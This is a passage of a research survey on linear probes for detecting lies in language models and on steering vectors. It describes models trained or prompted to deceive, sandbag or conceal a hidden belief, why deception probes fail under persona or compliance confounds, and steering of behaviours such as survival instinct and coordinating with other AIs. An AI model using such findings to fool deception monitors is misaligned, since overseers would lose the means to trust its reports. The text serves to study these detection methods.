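Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their best-known probe on pairs of instructions. They inserted a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal" as the model's reply, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a dishonest one. The probe, a logistic regression, learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the sentence true or false. This is meant to make the probe learn the intention to deceive instead of whether the statement is correct.

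To score a new reply, the researcher averages the probe's output over the reply's tokens. The researcher sets the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests from Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to deception. The tests used replies that Llama 3.3 70B wrote in much richer settings. These included role-playing a character with a reason to deceive, concealing insider trading, and deliberately underperforming on safety tests (sandbagging). According to Jayabahu's summary, the AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

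Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, wanted to use this probe on other models and first checked that their version worked. They trained it at layer 22 of the same model on the same instruction pairs, with true statements only. Both halves of each pair are the same true statement, so the training data in this version contain no lies. On the role-playing set, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of the deceptive replies at the 1% threshold, which they say matches the original. This is a reproduction in the strict sense, but it covers only one of the test settings.

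Cooney and colleagues also rebuilt the probe, which had originally caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. They could match that result only by setting the threshold the way the released code did. The paper describes one score per reply, but the code pooled the tokens from all the ordinary replies and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. When they calibrated on whole replies instead, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

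Pooling tokens across replies can set the threshold too low because long replies contribute most of the tokens. Suppose 98 ordinary replies have 100 tokens each and low scores, and two have 10 tokens each and high scores. The two short replies supply only 20 of the 9,820 tokens, or 0.2%, so the 99th percentile falls among the low scores. The probe then flags both short replies, and the false-positive rate is at least 2%. The reproduced AUROC of 0.963 does not depend on the threshold.

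### Other models and other lies

Casademunt and colleagues wanted to use the probe on a case of dishonesty that no researcher had set up. Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often make false statements about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests they know the facts. For each of two models, the researchers tried ten pairs of instructions at every layer and kept the combination that did best on their evaluation data. Even so, the AUROC on the original role-playing test was only 0.791 for Qwen3-32B and 0.817 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

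They then compared the probe with simply asking the model whether its own reply, presented as another model's, was accurate. They used GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, as an upper bound.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: false replies flagged | Qwen3-32B: truthful replies flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: false replies flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: truthful replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 86% | 43% | 69% | 3% |
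| Asking the same model | 81% | 8% | 96% | 29% |
| Asking GPT-4.1 mini | 90% | 6% | 99% | 7% |

On Qwen3-32B, a probe threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies flagged 43% of truthful replies on sensitive subjects. On the smaller model, the probe and the question did about equally well overall, and the probe took less compute. The probe clearly detected something relevant in both models, but the threshold did not carry over.

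*Liars' Bench* covers a wider range of lies, with 72,863 honest and dishonest replies from four open models in seven settings. According to the summary of its results in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), instruction-pair probes were close to chance in most settings when used with the 1% threshold. In the hardest setting, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and it lies by denying that it knows an answer it has given elsewhere. The benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12 in this setting on Llama 3.3 70B, so it usually scored the lies as more honest than the honest replies.

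A more flexible probe does not solve this. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested several types on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, at 20% and 66% of its depth. They added examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the usual training data. These are the AUROCs for a plain logistic regression, together with a probe trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half:

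| What the model lies about | Logistic regression, 20% depth | Logistic regression, 66% depth | Trained on the test set, 20% depth | Trained on the test set, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a persuasion game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Knowing a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

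None of the other general-purpose probes averaged more than 0.48 over the four settings, and probing deeper layers helped in some settings and hurt in others. A probe trained on the test set can use any shortcut the set contains, so the last two columns don't establish that the activations contain information about lying that the general probes miss. Al Zami and colleagues found a large shortcut in Llama's version of the last setting, where 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge and most honest replies claim it. Checking whether a reply contains a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

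They also retrained the instruction-pair probe at Llama's middle layer instead of the benchmark's layer 20, which raised its AUROC in that setting to 0.936. However, 2.5% of random directions at the same layer scored above 0.926, and at the 1% threshold the probe flagged none of the 139 lies. A fairer comparison uses only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The probe scored 0.779 on these, and 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733. Some signal therefore remains when the wording is fixed, but part of it may come from the topics, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions.

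Al Zami and colleagues proposed a replacement that needs no labelled lies. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction for detecting lies. On three of the four models, this direction carried over between settings better than probes trained on a single setting, but it did worse on Qwen2.5-72B. When they set a strict threshold, allowing each detector to flag 1% of the honest replies in the setting under test, none of the six caught half of the lies on any model.

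### When training can't separate truth from the expected answer

An AUROC near zero can look as if the model has learned to hide the truth. Jayabahu gives a simpler explanation, using the game in which a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. The game has four kinds of trial, and a probe trained on honest behaviour sees only the first two:

| Who asks | Secret bit | Expected answer | In the training data |
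|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | no |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | no |

As with the probes trained only on Alice's prompts, the two labels are identical in the training data, so a probe trained to predict the secret bit has the same weights as one trained to predict the expected answer. Even perfect accuracy on more ally trials can't show which of the two the probe tracks. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so a probe whose AUROC is *a* for the secret bit has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the expected answer. The AUROC of 0.006 that Jayabahu found for the secret bit is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer.

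Not every probe trained this way tracks the expected answer. Jayabahu prompted Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using several wordings of the instruction, and trained probes on the ally trials. For one wording, a probe trained on that wording and a probe trained on a reference wording both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the probe trained on that wording had an AUROC of 0.080, and the probe trained on the reference wording had an AUROC of 0.986. Only data in which the truth and the expected answer differ could have revealed this difference in advance.

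Instruction pairs have a related weakness, because the label records which instruction the model received and not whether it lied. Let d₁ be the share of replies that are lies after the honest instruction and d₂ the share after the dishonest one. If both instructions are equally common, the label matches actual lying in a share

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of cases. A model that lies 5% of the time after the first instruction and 75% after the second gives ½(0.95 + 0.75) = 0.85. A model that always follows its instructions gives 1, and then no test on that data can distinguish a lie detector from a detector of the instruction to lie. To tell them apart, a researcher needs replies that go against the instruction.

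### True and false answers under the same persona

von Klinski and colleagues built such a test from role-play. They wrote prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B then answered factual questions, such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun, once as the persona and once as the default assistant. To check what the assistant believed, the researchers sampled five of its answers to each question, and they discarded questions on which it disagreed with the facts. After a human review, 1,486 questions remained, which with two answers from each of three models makes 8,916 responses.

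In this form, the test would give a perfect score to a probe that detects only the type of prompt, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false answer follows a persona prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt. The flat-earther prompt, for example, now precedes both the claim that the Earth is flat and the assistant's statement that it is round. A probe can then succeed only by responding to the answers themselves.

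The change also reverses two things that normally go along with honesty. The true answer is now the less likely one, and it's the one that fails to play the persona the prompt asked for. To separate these factors, the researchers built three further tests, in each of which the true answer is on the wrong side of one confounder:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, followed by many rounds in which the model mostly gives them. Another wrong answer is then far more likely than a right one.
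- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree with Nora.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, 13, comes in round brackets, and a wrong one, 11, comes in square brackets.

The researchers evaluated eight probes from earlier work and adapted one of them to chats. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones were:

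| Training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Factual statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pairs, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pairs, PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
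| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

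Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-pair probe, in the third row, fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when the prompts no longer revealed the answer. The probe in the seventh row fell only from 0.906 to 0.901. It was trained on data from DolusChat, a set of almost 130,000 replies in which each prompt has both a truthful and a dishonest reply, so it could not have learned to rely on the prompt. It also scored 0.934 and 0.955 on the two Gemma models under the shared prompt. Other probes fell further on the Gemma models than on Llama. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 1.000 to 0.171.

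The probes failed mainly because of the persona prompt itself. The test also puts words into a model's reply that it would not have written there, so the researchers checked whether this explained the failure by placing both answers after the assistant prompt instead. The false answers are just as artificial in that position, but the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 on Llama, and seven of the nine existing probes did better than under the persona prompt.

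The three extra tests explain only part of the failure. Nearly every existing probe scored far below chance on compliance, so most seem to score broken instructions as dishonest. Unlikely replies can't be the only cause, because some of the same probes were perfect on the likelihood test. But the DolusChat probe had the lowest compliance score and still performed best under the shared persona prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests and still failed under that prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude from the Gemma 4 result that other confounders probably remain.

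Their new probe is trained on factual statements and their negations, plus questions that come with an order to give the wrong answer. The training data include both the obedient wrong answer and the disobedient right one, so the probe can't rely on obedience as a proxy for honesty. Adding these questions raised the score under the shared prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. The perfect scores on the three extra tests are to be expected, because the training data were designed to remove the confounders. The persona scores are better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. The average persona score was at least 0.900 on each of the three models, though on Gemma 3 the score for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was only 0.693. No other team has yet tested this probe, and all the personas came from short prompts in single exchanges, so it is too early to say that the results have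 held up.

### A separate probe for each kind of lie

If probes learn whatever their training prompts contrast, a researcher could choose a contrast that matches the kind of lie they want to detect. Natarajan and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 9B. They first trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes with different prompts, factual statements, layers and token selections. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other single factor accounted for more than 3%. They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

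| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original honest/dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single alternative, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The gain was largest on part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie about facts they know. AUROC there rose from 0.374 with the original instructions to 0.697 with instructions about dishonesty under pressure. In one example, a prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, but the model answered truthfully about a software fault. The original probe flagged this reply as deceptive, which fits the pattern that von Klinski and colleagues found with their compliance test.

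0.797 is too optimistic as a forecast, because a probe picked as the best of many after seeing the results may owe part of its score to luck. Natarajan and colleagues call it a ceiling. In their tests, the specialised probe that did best on half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the original probe in 12 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. Specialisation seems to help, but only moderately, and the probes' names are a rough guide to what they detect. Choosing a specialised probe also requires knowing in advance what kind of lie to expect.

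### Larger models and lies learned in training

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 70 billion parameters, and more capable models might lie in ways that are harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, with trivia questions and a wide range of prompts that led the models to lie. They compared four detectors:

- the instruction-pair probe
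- their own "Did you lie?" probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to that question
- a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions
- GPT-5.5 Pro, as a judge that reads the reply and the model's written reasoning

For lies that a prompt asks for, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies) and a general index of capability was between 0.41 and 0.71.

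Results were different for lies that a model had learned in training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and kept only replies in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the models acted on the belief in new situations. For instance, a model that takes the user to be a woman should use the feminine form "je suis allée" when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French. The models trained to hide a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of such cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one, which makes it less plausible that they had only learned a reflex.

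| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 0.75. Much of the loss therefore came from the threshold, which had been set on ordinary Alpaca replies and no longer suited the data. A better threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, but choosing one requires examples of the lies in question.

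When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to produce the same gender secret in an ordinary model, the instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions were still near chance in balanced accuracy. These two detectors seem to struggle with this kind of secret however the model acquires it. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened that probe.

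The judge that read the models' reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected those lies by looking for the hidden belief in the same reasoning, which gave the judge an advantage. They point out that this is hard to avoid, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Any test set is therefore limited to lies that some method has already detected.

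## Do steering vectors work as first reported?

Steering vectors are added to a model's activations to change what it writes. In 2023, four teams reported that they could change a model's topic, truthfulness or attitudes this way. Independent researchers have since reproduced the average effect of the most widely tested method, contrastive activation addition, on newer models, and random vectors of the same length don't produce it. But the method gives less precise control than first claimed. On about a third of questions, the vector pushes the model in the wrong direction, and gains on multiple-choice questions often fail to carry over to free text. Some related methods, first tested on only a few models, help some newer models but not others.

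### How each method builds its vector

The simplest method, activation addition, needs only two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" and, at one layer, subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's. They multiplied the result by a chosen strength and added it to the activations near the start of a new prompt. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding a "weddings" vector at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

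The current version of the paper also reports results on larger models. On prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, activation addition lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 (16%) for OPT-6.7B and from 0.114 to 0.108 (5%) for the newer Llama-3-8B. It also made OPT's text noticeably less fluent.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, aimed at truthfulness and steered attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside each attention layer. They trained a probe on each head, ranked the heads by the probes' accuracy on validation data, and steered only the best ones. At each token the model writes, the output x of a selected head becomes

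x' = x + ασθ

where θ is the direction from the average false activation to the average true one, σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along θ, and α is the strength. Including σ pushes each head in proportion to how much it normally varies. As Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) recount in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, the method significantly improved scores on TruthfulQA's misconception questions for LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. Those three models are close relatives, since Alpaca and Vicuna are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA.

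*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) extracted directions for concepts such as honesty by several methods, including PCA and difference in means, and reported the best results on TruthfulQA at the time.

Contrastive activation addition adds a vector to the residual stream, and computes it from a larger training set than activation addition uses. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023; often cited as Rimsky et al.), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues started from multiple-choice questions with one answer that shows a behaviour and one that shows its opposite. They appended each answer letter to the question in turn, recorded the activation at the letter, and averaged the difference over hundreds of questions. They then added this difference in means at every token after the user's prompt. They wrote that activation addition does not work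 consistently across behaviours and isn't robust to different prompts. Turner co-authored both this paper and the one that introduced activation addition.

They tested seven behaviours on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. These are the average probabilities that the larger model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 questions, with the vector applied at layer 13:

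| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

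Six of the seven behaviours moved as intended in both directions, but adding the sycophancy vector made the model slightly less sycophantic. Panickssery and colleagues nevertheless state that the method consistently steers all seven. The drop in sycophancy could be noise, since there were only 50 questions, and layers 14 and 15 usually worked better in this model. A more general weakness is that they chose the best layer using the same held-out questions on which they reported results. They also had GPT-4 rate free-text answers, and reported that all seven behaviours shifted in the intended direction.

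### The average effect on newer models

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, avoids that weakness by choosing the layer and strength on one set of questions and measuring the effect on another. Raj built vectors for the same seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Over 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, steering moved the average probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second. In Llama 2 7B, the procedure picked layer 13 for five of the seven behaviours, the layer Panickssery and colleagues had found best.

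Raj also compared the vectors with three kinds of control:

- random directions of the same length
- vectors built from the same examples after randomly swapping the two answers in each pair
- random directions scaled until they disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did

All three had an average effect close to zero. The gain therefore depends on the contrast between the answers and not just on the size of the disturbance, which is the main reason to say that the average effect has held up.

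The original claim that steering barely reduces a model's general abilities holds up less well. Panickssery and colleagues had checked this with 570 general-knowledge questions. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the loss on three benchmarks within a limit, then checked both the loss and the gain on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, the best permitted choice in 32 of 56 cases was no steering, and only nine of the other 24 settings passed both checks. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed. Some failures at the stricter limit may come from wide confidence intervals rather than real damage. But the settings chosen under the three-point limit lowered accuracy on school mathematics, which the limit didn't cover, by an average of 10 points. That test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

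Some behaviours are easier to steer than others, and their ranking is similar across models. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) tested contrastive activation addition on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, using 40 datasets that covered political and religious views, personality traits, attitudes to power and shutdown, sycophancy and truthfulness. The rank correlation between the two models' results was 0.77, and Tan and colleagues also found high correlations with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that how well steering works depends more on the dataset than on the model.

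### Questions pushed the wrong way

Tan and colleagues' main finding was about individual questions. They measured the model's preference by its logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities:

d = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

They computed d at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope is the "steerability". It is positive if adding the vector moves the model towards the behaviour and negative if adding it moves the model away from it. Earlier papers had reported averages over all questions, which can hide many reversals.

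Suppose a dataset has eight questions, and on half of them the answer that shows the behaviour is labelled B. Adding a steering vector changes d as follows:

| Label of the intended answer | Change in d on each question | Average |
|---|---|---|
| B | +4, +3, +3, +2 | +3 |
| A | +1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.5 |
| Either | all eight | +1.25 |

Three of the eight questions moved the wrong way, even though the average change was in the intended direction. The averages for the two labels suggest this happened because the vector pushes harder towards the letter B than towards the behaviour. If it pushes towards the behaviour by b and towards B by c, the average change is b + c when the intended answer is B and b − c when it is A. Here b = 1.25 and c = 1.75. Balancing the labels in the test cancels c out of the overall average, but the vector still pushes towards B.

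Tan and colleagues found this kind of bias in real vectors, even though they had randomised the labels in the training data. The vector for one corrigibility dataset worked better when the intended answer was B, and the vector for a self-awareness dataset worked better when it was A. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering generally worked better towards "Yes". These two biases explained a large part of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

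In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Tan and colleagues checked whether they had used the wrong layer for the worst datasets, but the layer they had used was nearly always the best one. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, then retested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets from the same collection. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

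Steering can move d in the wrong direction without changing the model's answer. If d falls from 5 to 4, for example, the probability of the intended answer falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%. The share of reversed questions therefore overstates how often steering produces the opposite behaviour. But because some questions are reversed, a user can't rely on the vector to have the intended effect on any particular input.

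### Changes to the prompt

A steering vector that works only with the prompts used to build it would have little practical use. Tan and colleagues built vectors from ordinary prompts and tested them on prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For a dataset about believing that no humans are watching, one such instruction was "You believe you are being watched by humans."

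Behaviours that were steerable with the ordinary prompts generally remained so with the new ones. The rank correlation between steerability with the two sets of prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. These correlations reflect only the order of the datasets, though, and the vectors were weaker on average with the new prompts, especially in Qwen. For several behaviours they transferred badly.

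Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both prompts. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer was weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. If the relationship is real, it is a drawback, because people usually want a steering vector when a model isn't behaving as they wish.

### Which behaviours resist steering?

The same experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat offer an explanation for the differences between behaviours. Braun's longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), tests two geometric measures that researchers can compute from the training activations before steering.

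Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences that went into it. Suppose that two questions give the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4). Each has a length of 5, but their average, (3, 0), has a length of only 3, because the second numbers cancel. The cosine similarity of each difference with the average is 3/5 = 0.6. Whenever all the differences have the same length, the average similarity equals

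length of the steering vector ÷ length of one difference

In Braun's most steerable datasets, the individual activation differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones more than four times as long. If all the differences within a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity to the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

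The other measure is how well the two classes of answer separate along the steering vector. Braun projected all the activations onto the line through the two class averages and divided the distance between the averages by the typical standard deviation within a class. If the averages lie at −1 and +1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a separation of 4, and a standard deviation of 2 gives a separation of 1, where the classes overlap heavily.

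Both measures were significantly correlated with the size of the steering effect and with the share of reversed questions. The correlation with effect size is partly due to vector length. Low agreement makes a vector shorter, and Braun added each vector at its natural length, so some effects were small only because the vector was short. The correlation with the share of reversed questions is better evidence, because lengthening a vector should mostly enlarge its effects without changing their signs.

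Directional agreement can help predict which behaviours will resist steering, but it is less clear that low agreement causes the failures. Braun built vectors from seven types of training prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. Those additions made the individual differences agree more closely, but no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others.

Braun concludes that adding one constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along a single direction. Tan and colleagues had raised the same possibility. They also suggested that the datasets might be too small or poor in quality, or that a label such as "myopic" might cover several behaviours that the model represents separately.

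Braun also found that other directions, fitted to separate the two classes, separated them completely even in the less steerable datasets. Braun fitted those directions to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and displayed the same activations. In a space with that many dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate 1,000 points however they are labelled, so the result doesn't show that the model represents the behaviour clearly along those directions. Testing the directions on held-out activations would show whether the separation is real.

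### From multiple choice to free text

Most of these results come from questions with two fixed answers, which are easy to score but unlike ordinary use. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give an example using Llama 2 7B Chat and the corrigibility vector. When asked for permission to make its tone more formal and given two choices, the model chose "Yes, I authorize this change." When they removed the choices, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

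For a broader test, they had GPT-4 write continuations of 50 open-ended prompts, one showing the behaviour and one opposing it, and measured how steering changed the likelihood that Llama gave to each. These are the changes for the quarter of continuations on which the unsteered model was furthest from the intended behaviour, on a normalised scale:

| Method and target | Rise in intended continuations | Fall in opposing continuations |
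|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Contrastive activation addition, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive activation addition, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive activation addition, immediate rewards | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Contrastive activation addition, more hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Pres and colleagues conclude that contrastive activation addition works less well than first reported. The vectors for corrigibility and immediate rewards made even the intended continuations less likely, but the likelihood of the opposing continuations fell further, so the model's relative preference still shifted by 0.03 in the intended direction. The evidence is also thin, since a quarter of 50 prompts is about a dozen, and Llama might not have written anything like GPT-4's text.

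Raj's test let the models write their own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored replies to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4 without knowing which had been steered. The averages over the four models were:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

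Steering could raise or lower sycophancy. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it didn't increase them, and the hallucination vector seemed to raise hallucination slightly whether Raj added or subtracted it. These settings had moved the multiple-choice answers in the intended direction on the validation questions, so free text is the harder test. Steering also occasionally produced replies that never ended. This affected at least one reply in 12 of 288 sets of three. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1, and Raj excluded them from the scores.

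The refusal row also illustrates a problem with a common score, the rating with the vector added minus the rating with the vector subtracted. Without a comparison to the unsteered model, this score can't show whether adding the vector, subtracting it, or both had the intended effect. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) used it to compare several ways of building a vector on free text, and difference in means did best on most datasets. In Raj's data, the score for refusal would be 2.51 − 2.25 = 0.26, which looks like a modest success even though adding the vector did not increase refusal. The sycophancy vector in the original 13-billion-parameter model would also get a positive score, 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04.

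Steering can work in longer texts when the target is a simple property. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used steering vectors to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. The vectors changed these properties, but high strengths consistently led to repetition and invented facts. Panickssery and colleagues also observed that large multipliers degraded free text. Prompting gave weaker control but preserved quality, and combining it with moderate steering gave the best balance between control and quality.

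Results for personal writing style are less encouraging. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for a range of writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and used them to steer summaries and emails. The effect varied greatly between preferences and could weaken when they moved from a vector's training examples to the writing task. With every method they tried for combining vectors, each preference showed much less strongly in the text as they added vectors.

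### Truthfulness methods on newer models

Inference-time intervention did best in Pres and colleagues' comparison. This independently replicates only its effect on likelihoods, on a newer model. *REAL* (2025) also reports higher scores on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA with the same kind of vector, but it tests a modified method because it chose the attention heads differently.

More truthful answers may also be less useful. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) used Llama-2-7B-Chat to test a variant of steering that changes only some replies and adapts the strength to each. As the strength and the number of steered heads increased, truthfulness kept rising but informativeness fell. A model can score well on truthfulness by saying little, so a gain on TruthfulQA means more when the paper also reports how informative the answers were.

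DoLa, another method for making answers more factual, has a poorer record. It compares the next-token probabilities after the last layer with those an earlier layer would give, and favours tokens whose probability has risen, without adding a vector. The paper that introduced DoLa reported results only on the original LLaMA models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models from seven families. Even with the settings that gave each model its highest accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with a single correct answer, accuracy rose in only two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three.

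The two models that improved were older ones, LLaMA 7B (from 26% to 32%) and Pythia 6.9B (from 23% to 26%). The largest fall was in Qwen 2 72B, from 44% to 39%. Part of the original gain came from a scoring error. The original evaluation used DoLa's raw scores as log probabilities without normalising them, which can favour answers of a particular length. On a TruthfulQA measure that allows several correct answers, the reported rise for LLaMA 7B was from 0.41 to 0.64. With correct scoring, Da Silva and colleagues found a rise to 0.52.

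They think the method rests on the false assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low, then rose sharply at the same layer. Comparing the last layer with an early one therefore does little to identify the right answer.

### Function vectors and task vectors on 36 models

*Steering off Course* also tested two methods meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. Given pairs such as "hot → cold", a model can usually infer that it should produce opposites. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to this ability. The researcher adds it to the model's residual stream as the model processes a prompt with no examples. A task vector is the activation at one layer after the model has read the examples,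 and it replaces the corresponding activation when the model processes a prompt without them.

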